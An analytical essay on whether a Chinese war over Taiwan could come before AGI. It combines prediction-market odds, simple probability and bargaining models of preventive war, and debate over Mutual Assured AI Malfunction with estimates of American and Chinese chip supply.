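Prices on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting market, implied a 13 percent chance in late July 2026 that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to Orrery's tracking page, *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* Polymarket uses the United Nations as its main source for settling the bet. Only about $16,000 had changed hands in the previous day, so a few traders could have moved the price. Struct, another tracking site, showed 15 percent for the same question a couple of months earlier, and 7 percent for an invasion by the end of 2026.

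Polymarket's blockade question is narrower than its name suggests. Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025) explains that China must use or threaten force to restrict foreign commercial traffic to or from Taiwan's main ports or airports. According to Struct, sanctions, customs delays and electronic jamming without physical enforcement do not count, nor do incidents confined to islets. The inspection or seizure of a single ship does not count either, unless it is part of an enforced pattern that denies access.

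The market-implied chance of a blockade of Taiwan by the end of June 2026 peaked at 24 percent in October 2025. It had fallen to 10 percent by 30 December, even as China held live-fire drills nearby, and to about 1 percent shortly before the deadline. Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because time was running out.

These rules matter because a quarantine like the CSIS example off Kaohsiung would be a serious crisis over Taiwan, yet quite possibly neither question would resolve "yes".

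### The argument that war could come first

*AI 2027* and most similar forecasts assume that any war between the United States and China would be largely about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a decent chance of a war before either government takes AGI seriously, for reasons unrelated to AGI. China is building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries. Xi is in his seventies and would probably like unification to be his legacy. He may also believe that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken China relative to the United States after the next few years.

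The argument depended on the forecast dates current at the time. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, run with Lifland's estimates, forecast the Automated Coder in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought 22 percent was a bit high and had bet accordingly. But even if the chance was somewhat lower, there were still several years in which a war could interrupt AI development, mainly by cutting off Taiwan's chips.

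The author also complained that AI forecasters rarely say whether they allow for such a war. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention one. In another scenario, China did not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. The author argued that it is reasonable to leave war out of a model, but that forecasters should say when they have done so and estimate how likely war is.

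The obvious objection is that short AI timelines leave less time for an unrelated war to come before AGI. The author conceded in a footnote that anyone confident that we will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Kokotajlo objected in the comments to the post's account of his views, and the author changed a claim about "the forecasters behind AI 2027" to one about some of them. The objection from short timelines has become much stronger since. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a war would have to start within about a year to come first, and US intelligence agencies see no current plan for an invasion in 2027.

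The complaint about unstated assumptions is still partly valid. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about its assumptions, and said that its forecasts would from then on assume development "as fast as is technically feasible". That seems to exclude war, but the group's example of what it excludes is government intervention. The November update assumes only that there is no substantial "deliberate slowdown", which does not rule out a war that slows AI by destroying chip factories. Neither update gives odds of a war.

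### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on AI timelines. Suppose that war and AGI each have a constant yearly rate, *w* for war and *a* for AGI, and that neither affects the other. In any short stretch of time, the chance of war is proportional to *w* and the chance of AGI to *a*. Whenever the first of the two arrives, the probability that it is war is therefore

*w* / (*w* + *a*).

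With an annual war rate of 0.04 and an annual AGI rate of 0.20, war comes first with probability 0.04/0.24, or about 17 percent. If the AGI rate is 0.10 instead, the probability rises to 0.04/0.14, or about 29 percent, because there is more time for a war to start before AGI arrives, even though the chance of war in any given year is the same.

These probabilities have no time limit. Over five years, the faster AGI rate gives about a 12 percent chance that war comes first, a 58 percent chance that AGI comes first, and a 30 percent chance that neither happens.

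Current forecasts imply higher rates for both events. A 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI between November 2026 and the end of 2027 corresponds to a yearly rate of roughly 0.38 to 0.92. Polymarket's 13 percent chance of an invasion over 17 months corresponds to a yearly rate of about 0.10.

| Yearly rate of AGI | War first, if war's rate is 0.04 | War first, if war's rate is 0.10 |
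|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.38 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.92 | 4% | 10% |

The answer varies by a factor of five or more with the choice of AI forecast, and by a factor of about two with the choice of war forecast. Someone who accepts the November update can reasonably consider "war first" less likely than not, but someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s cannot.

Constant rates fit Taiwan poorly, though. If the danger of war is low in 2027 and rises after the January 2028 election, the table overstates the chance of war coming first when AGI arrives on the November schedule. It may understate that chance if AGI arrives a few years later.

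### Why the two rates are not independent

The formula also assumes that Beijing and Washington would behave the same way whether or not AGI was near. If fear of an American lead tripled the war rate in the example from 0.04 to 0.12, while the AGI rate stayed at 0.20, the chance of war coming first would rise from 17 to about 38 percent. If Beijing decided to wait for better military AI and the war rate halved, the chance would fall to 9 percent. Both changes in the war rate are assumptions that the formula cannot test.

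Leaders can only react to AGI if they expect it. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese Communist Party would have merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. In August the AI Futures Project judged this had apparently not happened, though it expected that some people in China had started to take AGI more seriously. The prospect of AGI had therefore probably had little effect on the risk of war by then. This could change quickly if AI visibly took over AI research.

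The effect of a war on AI is easier to predict than the reverse. A war would delay AGI by disrupting the chip supply, but this would not affect which came first. War could also change what governments want from AI. The LessWrong post warns that leaders might recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting and respond with secret crash programmes and attacks on data centres. A war that began over Taiwan's status could then become a war over AI, although the two sides might sabotage each other so badly that AGI came much later.

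Some events would change both rates. An international agreement to slow AI would lower the AGI rate, and governments could hardly reach one without relations that also make war less likely. A collapse in relations could raise both rates, as each side raced to build AI and prepared to fight.

### A multiplied forecast from 2023

An earlier forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), did include a Taiwan war in its calculation. The paper, entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasts whether AI will be able to do most human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It splits the question into ten conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

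| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
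| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as their main example of war, and point out that sanctions alone could shut down most of the world's AI chip production. Their 30 percent chance of derailment covers any war, but only if it would push AGI past 2043, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an invasion.

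They also allowed for dependence between war and AGI. They expected war to become substantially more likely in a world on track for AGI, because a rival power might lash out if it saw that its exports, military strength and standing were about to collapse. Their example was Russia facing an American AGI.

Removing the war term raises their overall probability only from 0.4 to about 0.6 percent, because the technical conditions had already made AGI so unlikely. To the objection that any product of ten probabilities will be small, they replied that they had made each estimate properly conditional on the others.

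Events since 2023 have gone against their technical pessimism. China has not invaded Taiwan, and Lifland and colleagues now give at least a 35 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would not meet the 2023 definition, which also requires cheap robots and enormous production of chips. But treating the first three conditions as certain and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the product from 0.4 to about 10 percent. The war term then lowers the product by more than four percentage points instead of about 0.2, so a war over Taiwan matters more to the forecasts of people who are more confident about the technology.

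## When does an expected shift in power lead to war?

States that expect to grow weaker relative to a rival sometimes fight while they still have a good chance of winning, but most shifts in power pass without a war. Leaders' choices depend on how large and how certain they think the shift is, whether force could stop it, how damaging a war would be, and whether they trust the rival not to exploit its new strength. An AI breakthrough could cause a very large shift, but it is much less clear that fighting over Taiwan would stop it.

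A state starts a preventive war because fighting now looks better than fighting later. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation considers preventive attack the most relevant route from an AGI race to conflict. He distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to attack. His term "preventive attack" is broader than preventive war, covering cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers.

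### Van Evera's windows

Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states is about to change sharply. He distinguished a window of opportunity, a fading chance to gain something by force, from a window of vulnerability, a growing danger of attack or coercion. A declining state can face both at once. For example, if Beijing expected American AI to advance far beyond China's, it might fear losing its chance to take Taiwan and then facing demands from Washington.

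Van Evera thought windows do harm even when they don't lead to war. A declining state hurries its diplomacy and takes more risks in a crisis. A rising state has reason to hide its ambitions until it is strong, so its reassurances are hard to believe. He also thought leaders often exaggerate windows. This matters for AI because leaders would have to act on forecasts, and even the forecasters have changed their dates by years within a few months.

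A declining state might want to fight before its window closes, but that doesn't explain why the rising state, which would usually do better by waiting, fails to offer enough concessions to prevent a war.

### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do damage worth 20 to each of them. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 30. Fearon concentrated on two reasons they might miss such a deal. They may misjudge each other, because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has reason to bluff. Or they may both see an acceptable deal but have no way to guarantee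 that it will be kept.

AI could make the misjudgements worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government can count planes and missiles, but existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise. Two governments could go to war, each believing that its AI gave it the advantage. One of them might also not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

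The commitment problem is harder to solve with better information. Suppose that in a year one of the two states will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. It can promise now to keep to an even split, but by then it could expect 70 from fighting, and no court or police force would stop it from demanding that much. Its rival can foresee this. Even if the rising state is sincere today, it may be unable to bind next year's government.

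The rising state could compensate the declining state in advance by giving up more now. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found that the speed of the shift is crucial to whether this works. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make a small concession at each step, and the declining state never loses enough at once to justify a war. If power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate for, the bargain fails, even when both governments understand the situation perfectly.

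This is why a sudden "intelligence explosion" worries people who study war more than steady progress does. AI might ease the problem, though. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps give states new ways to make binding commitments. But governments would need to trust such a system before the shift in power, when they have the least experience with it.

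### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is an example of an expected shift in power leading to war. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon amounted to an oil embargo. The Japanese navy had fuel for perhaps two years. Congress had also voted in 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American fleet in late 1941, but would fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

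In 1941, Washington offered to restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. But Japan would then have depended for its oil on a country that had just cut it off and would soon be far stronger at sea. Nothing could have guaranteed that the United States would still supply that oil in 1944. Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in December, though many of them doubted they could win a long war. They hoped early victories would persuade the Americans to settle.

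The case also shows a limit of the theory, because American policy had created much of the window. Officials in Washington meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but it gave Tokyo a reason to hurry by setting a date on which Japanese ships would run out of fuel. Export controls on chips could give Beijing a similar reason.

The war also failed to stop the shift Japan feared. The attack sank battleships and ended American reluctance to fight, but the shipyards were out of reach. The United States then built ships faster than Japanese planners had expected. Mueller cites Japan as an example of strategic desperation driving a state into a disastrous war, and "desperation" seems right. Leaders who think the status quo is intolerable may fight at odds they would otherwise reject.

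One war cannot show how often such fears lead to war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it knew that the Soviet Union, a hostile rival, was working on a bomb. Some Americans called for a preventive war before the country lost this enormous advantage, but President Truman did not start one.

### A simple model

A small model helps separate the beliefs that leaders would have to hold. A declining state and its rival are now disputing a stake worth 1, and everything they will dispute in future is worth *W*. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a war later with probability *p*₂. War would reduce its payoff by *c*.

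If it fights now and wins, it gets both stakes, so war is worth *p*₁(1 + *W*) − *c* on average. If it accepts peace, the most the rival can offer today is the whole of today's stake, worth 1. Later, the rival will concede only what the weakened state could expect to win by fighting, which is *W* times *p*₂. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + *Wp*₂. (This leaves out the cost of a later war, which slightly flatters peace.) The state fights if

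*W*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁ + *c*.

The left side is what the state will lose by becoming weaker. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now, which is the part of today's stake it might fail to win plus the cost of the war.

If the future is worth nine times as much as the present (*W* = 9), the state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and war costs 1, then the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 1.5, so the state fights. War is worth 4 to it and peace only 2.8, even though the rival has offered everything it can today.

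If the shift in power has only a 40 percent chance of happening, the left side falls to 1.08, which is less than 1.5, and the state stays at peace. With these numbers, the state fights only if it thinks the shift is at least 56 percent likely.

The 56 percent is based on invented numbers and only illustrates how much doubt can affect the result. AGI might also arrive without shifting the balance of power, so the chance that it causes a shift is lower than the chance that it arrives. A leader who accepted the top of the AI Futures Project's range for AGI before 2028, 65 percent, and thought there was a 60 percent chance that AGI would give the rival a decisive advantage, would put the chance of such a shift at 39 percent. Some leaders may respond to doubt less calmly than the formula implies. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that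 uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

The model also shows Powell's point about speed. If the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in three yearly steps of 0.1, the left side is only 0.9 for the first step, well short of 1.5. The state can wait a year and reconsider while it still has a 40 percent chance of winning.

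The model also assumes that war stops the shift, the assumption that fits Taiwan worst. Even destroying TSMC's factories would leave existing American data centres running. Japan's planners wrongly made a similar assumption. If war has only some chance of stopping the shift, the left side is multiplied by that chance. A state that thinks the shift 80 percent likely, and gives war a 60 percent chance of stopping it, has 1.3 on the left and does not fight. If war cannot stop the shift, the left side is zero and the preventive motive disappears. A Chinese government could still attack Taiwan to gain the island, but it would then be fighting for today's stake, and fear of American AI would add little to its reasons.

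### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study of preventive war over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). It builds a framework from earlier research on power shifts, including Fearon's, and applies it to three scenarios in which the pressure to act could lead to war. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Three of them correspond to terms in the model.

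| RAND's variable | Place in the model | When an attack over AI becomes more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | *W*, *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the chance of the shift | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and military dominance, quickly and for a long time. |
| How well preventive action would work | The chance that force stops the shift | AI development depends on a few vulnerable sites. |
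| What preventive action would cost | *c* | Leaders believe they can avoid a general war. |
| Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable | None: the rival always uses its strength | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger. |

The last variable is whether a state expects another to use its growing power against it. This helps explain why Britain does not contemplate war whenever American technology advances. Beijing and Washington, however, are usually suspicious of each other, and Taiwan gives each of them something specific to fear.

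Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, because an attack makes sense only if a long chain of beliefs holds, and each can fail. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a strike might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that it is hard to imagine either government fighting a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

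"Low" is a judgement from May 2025, based on theory and scenarios because there is no record of past AGI races from which to calculate a rate. It also rested partly on leaders' disbelief in the strongest claims about AGI. According to Clark, the danger depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI's most dramatic possibilities seriously. This puts people who advise governments on AI in an awkward position, because they want leaders to understand the technology, but a leader who accepts the strongest claims about it also has the strongest reason to attack. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, it will be easier to persuade leaders of those claims.

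Burdette and Demelash also consider a preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, although the usual worry is about the side that is behind. Their view has some support in the model. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works. It may be at the peak of its relative strength, so *p*₁ is high, and its own AI might let it attack more effectively and with smaller losses. A state that is behind would have to act on a forecast and attack a rival that may already be stronger.

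The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without starting a war, which is a reason not to overstate this finding. But the finding does mean that the leading country could also be the one to attack. If American companies reach AGI first, the United States may be more tempted to attack than China.

### What nuclear weapons change

In the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that the AI race gives governments less reason for preventive attack than many people suppose. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state with a secure nuclear force would keep that protection even if AGI gave a rival much faster growth or better drones.

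To remove its rival's nuclear deterrent, the state with AGI would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. For a disarming strike, it would need to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Fearon doubts that any AI could be confident of success in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test beforehand. The rival could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the country or delivering them by underwater drone.

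Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They compare speculation about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas' pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if the threats have no limits, policymakers have nothing useful to discuss. That is a fair point about policy, but it does not show that the threats are unreal. His argument is much stronger when applied to the AI of the next few years, which would still have to act through factories, sensors and missiles that other people can observe and counter.

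In the model, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war and limit how far a state's position can decline. If *c* were 3 instead of 1, the declining state in the example would stay at peace even if it were certain of the shift. But this protection is strongest for a country's own territory, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. On balance, he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Forces invading Taiwan would be exposed at sea as they crossed the strait.

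Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its forces are weaker. If a crisis over Taiwan worked this way, an AI lead would matter less than in a purely conventional war, but the danger of a nuclear exchange would grow with how much both sides cared about the island.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

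*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that governments will not stand by while a rival builds superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself threatens everyone. Either outcome gives other states a reason to sabotage the project. They could covertly corrupt a training run, for instance, or destroy the computers and power supply. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

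The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of the great powers' current situation and partly as a policy for keeping it stable. Under this policy, governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill many people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid panic.

Several critics doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects would be believed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats these objections and adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able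 to block their attack, so the threat could encourage it to race harder.

It is also hard to know when to strike, because AI research has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

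Intelligence about a secret programme is likely to be poor as well. In the late 1940s, American analysts thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely take place in 1953, but it happened in August 1949. A slower advance would be easier to detect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that if the final advance to superintelligence took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough surprised it.

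Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike before the other finishes its AI project. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's laboratories for signs that it was time to strike.

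In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as a threat to their survival. They think stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM creates a new danger, but a weaker one to the objection that sabotage would fail, because the impulse to attack is more dangerous if sabotage doesn't work and the state has to try a larger attack.

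Mazarr would prefer mutual promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring attacks by making the American AI industry able to survive them. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Mueller points out that a country cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Deliberate exposure would be difficult in the United States anyway, because most of the facilities are privately owned and many duplicate one another.

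Mazarr bases his case on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that no single step will offer complete dominance. If so, Powell's theory supports his conclusion, because gradual shifts in power leave room for bargains. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes that expectation less certain. But faster research does not immediately produce military power, because someone still has to build the weapons.

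### Would sabotage replace war or lead to it?

Sabotage could do either, depending on what the state would have done otherwise. Suppose that sabotage itself lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.2, has a 60 percent chance of stopping the shift, and leaves today's bargain intact. Suppose also, for now, that the rival does not respond with war.

| Choice | Value if the shift is certain | Value if the shift has a 40% chance |
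|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2.80 | 4.42 |
| War | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Sabotage | 4.22 | 4.87 |

Without the option of sabotage, a state that is certain of the shift would go to war, so sabotage gives it a slightly better alternative. This is the hopeful case for MAIM. But sabotage also gives a state that sees only a 40 percent chance of the shift, and would otherwise have stayed at peace, a reason to attack its rival's computers. If the rival might respond with war, that state would still choose sabotage as long as it put the risk below about 42 percent. Its sabotage could therefore lead to a war that it would never have chosen to start.

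The assumptions are favorable to sabotage, because an operation that stays cheap and deniable may be too small to matter. Mueller observes that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, since the attacker expects to escape blame, but that attacks small enough to conceal may have limited effects. Crippling the American AI industry by physical force would take far more than a few small attacks, and neither side could hide an air or missile campaign. If covert sabotage failed, a government would have to accept its rival's lead or take much more visible action.

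The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a state losing the AI race from attacking its rival's AI projects. Rehman and colleagues suggest that such a state could accept an exchange of attacks if its rival had more to lose. The rival would then have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI industry, and a worse threat is harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out.

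Taiwan complicates the distinction between sabotage and war. The critics' point about hundreds of targets applies to the American homeland, whereas Taiwan's chip factories are concentrated in a few places. Resilience inside the United States would leave those factories vulnerable, and Mueller warns that an adversary can choose to attack whatever a defence leaves unprotected. A covert cyberattack on TSMC might pass as sabotage. Missile strikes on its factories, or a blockade that cut off their fuel, would be acts of war against Taiwan whatever the motive, and the United States would have to decide whether to fight.

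## What would a war over Taiwan do to American and Chinese AI?

If a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories, the United States would lose far more new compute than China would. The United States would probably still have several times as much compute as China for a few years, because American companies already have many chips installed and China depends on Taiwanese chips too. That lead could disappear if Chinese chip production grew much faster than expected, or if China captured Taiwan's factories and got them working.

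### The American lead

American AI laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best models that American companies have released. That may understate the gap, since the American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may widen the gap to as much as nine months, Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

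The lead in compute is larger. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Parrack considers it more important than a few months' lead in research, because more chips can run more AI researchers, experiments and workers.

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure is crude because it ignores memory, networking and software. China also publishes little about its data centres, so outsiders have to estimate what is in them.

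Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment and estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which Huawei chips were available to fill them. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

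### Where the new chips come from

Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2019, according to a 2021 estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC had no factories in Arizona then. In 2022 it said its first two factories there would together make more than 600,000 wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, each year once complete.

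Packaging is further behind. In October 2025 Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, said it expected its new Arizona plant to start production in early 2028. If a war began in 2027, plants in Arizona could make AI chips but might have trouble packaging them. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico that could take some of the work, though switching a chip to a different packaging method takes time.

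Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, is more pessimistic. It estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

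Export controls limit Huawei to 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, which are older than TSMC's best, and leave it short of fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times as much total compute as Huawei, if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

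China makes up part of the difference with foreign chips, mostly manufactured by TSMC. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is almost nine times the power Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's computers use. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

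China's best-known laboratories also rely on foreign chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek served its users mostly with Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. This is starting to change. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek said Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

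### The 2026 chip rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both loosened and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. In January it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In May, BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

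A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from renting compute in third-country data centres to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out to the computing power of about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

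If BIS enforces the rule strictly, China's rented compute will fall well short of the 2.8 million H100s forecast in October, but enforcement is uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers two possible directions for American policy, a bargain with Beijing and much stricter enforcement, and thinks a path between them is more likely. Strict enforcement would also reduce the compute China could lose in a war, which could affect Beijing's willingness to start one.

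### How the damage would spread

Deliveries of new chips would stop first. An invasion would probably close the factories within days. A blockade might close them after some weeks, when the island's power stations ran short of fuel. A quarantine might do little harm at first, because finished chips are light and usually leave by air. Data centres would keep growing for a while as companies installed chips that had already left the island. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month lag between the sale of a Huawei chip and its use, and the lag might be similar for American companies.

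Installed chips would keep running as long as they had electricity and spare parts. American companies could keep training and running models at roughly the scale they had reached when the war began, but they would have to divide a nearly fixed stock of chips between research and paying customers. They could still improve their algorithms. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* quotes an estimate from *AI 2027* that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. If that is right, progress would slow considerably but continue.

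China would be less able to rely on the chips it rents. The US government would almost certainly press the owners of foreign data centres to cut off Chinese customers, and many of those owners need American chips and software.

Other chipmakers would then try to fill the gap. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions two estimates of how long this would take. One, from a report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from a much gloomier discussion, is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

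Twenty months looks too short to replace TSMC's volume, even if a competitor could match its technology by then. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not start volume production there until late 2024, although it had its own engineers and suppliers. Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories, but Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for their processes, and every other chip company would want the same capacity. A fifteen-year delay would require factories outside Taiwan to lose their machines and materials too. Several years seems the most reasonable guess, and TSMC's Arizona factories would shorten the wait if the packaging plants there were ready.

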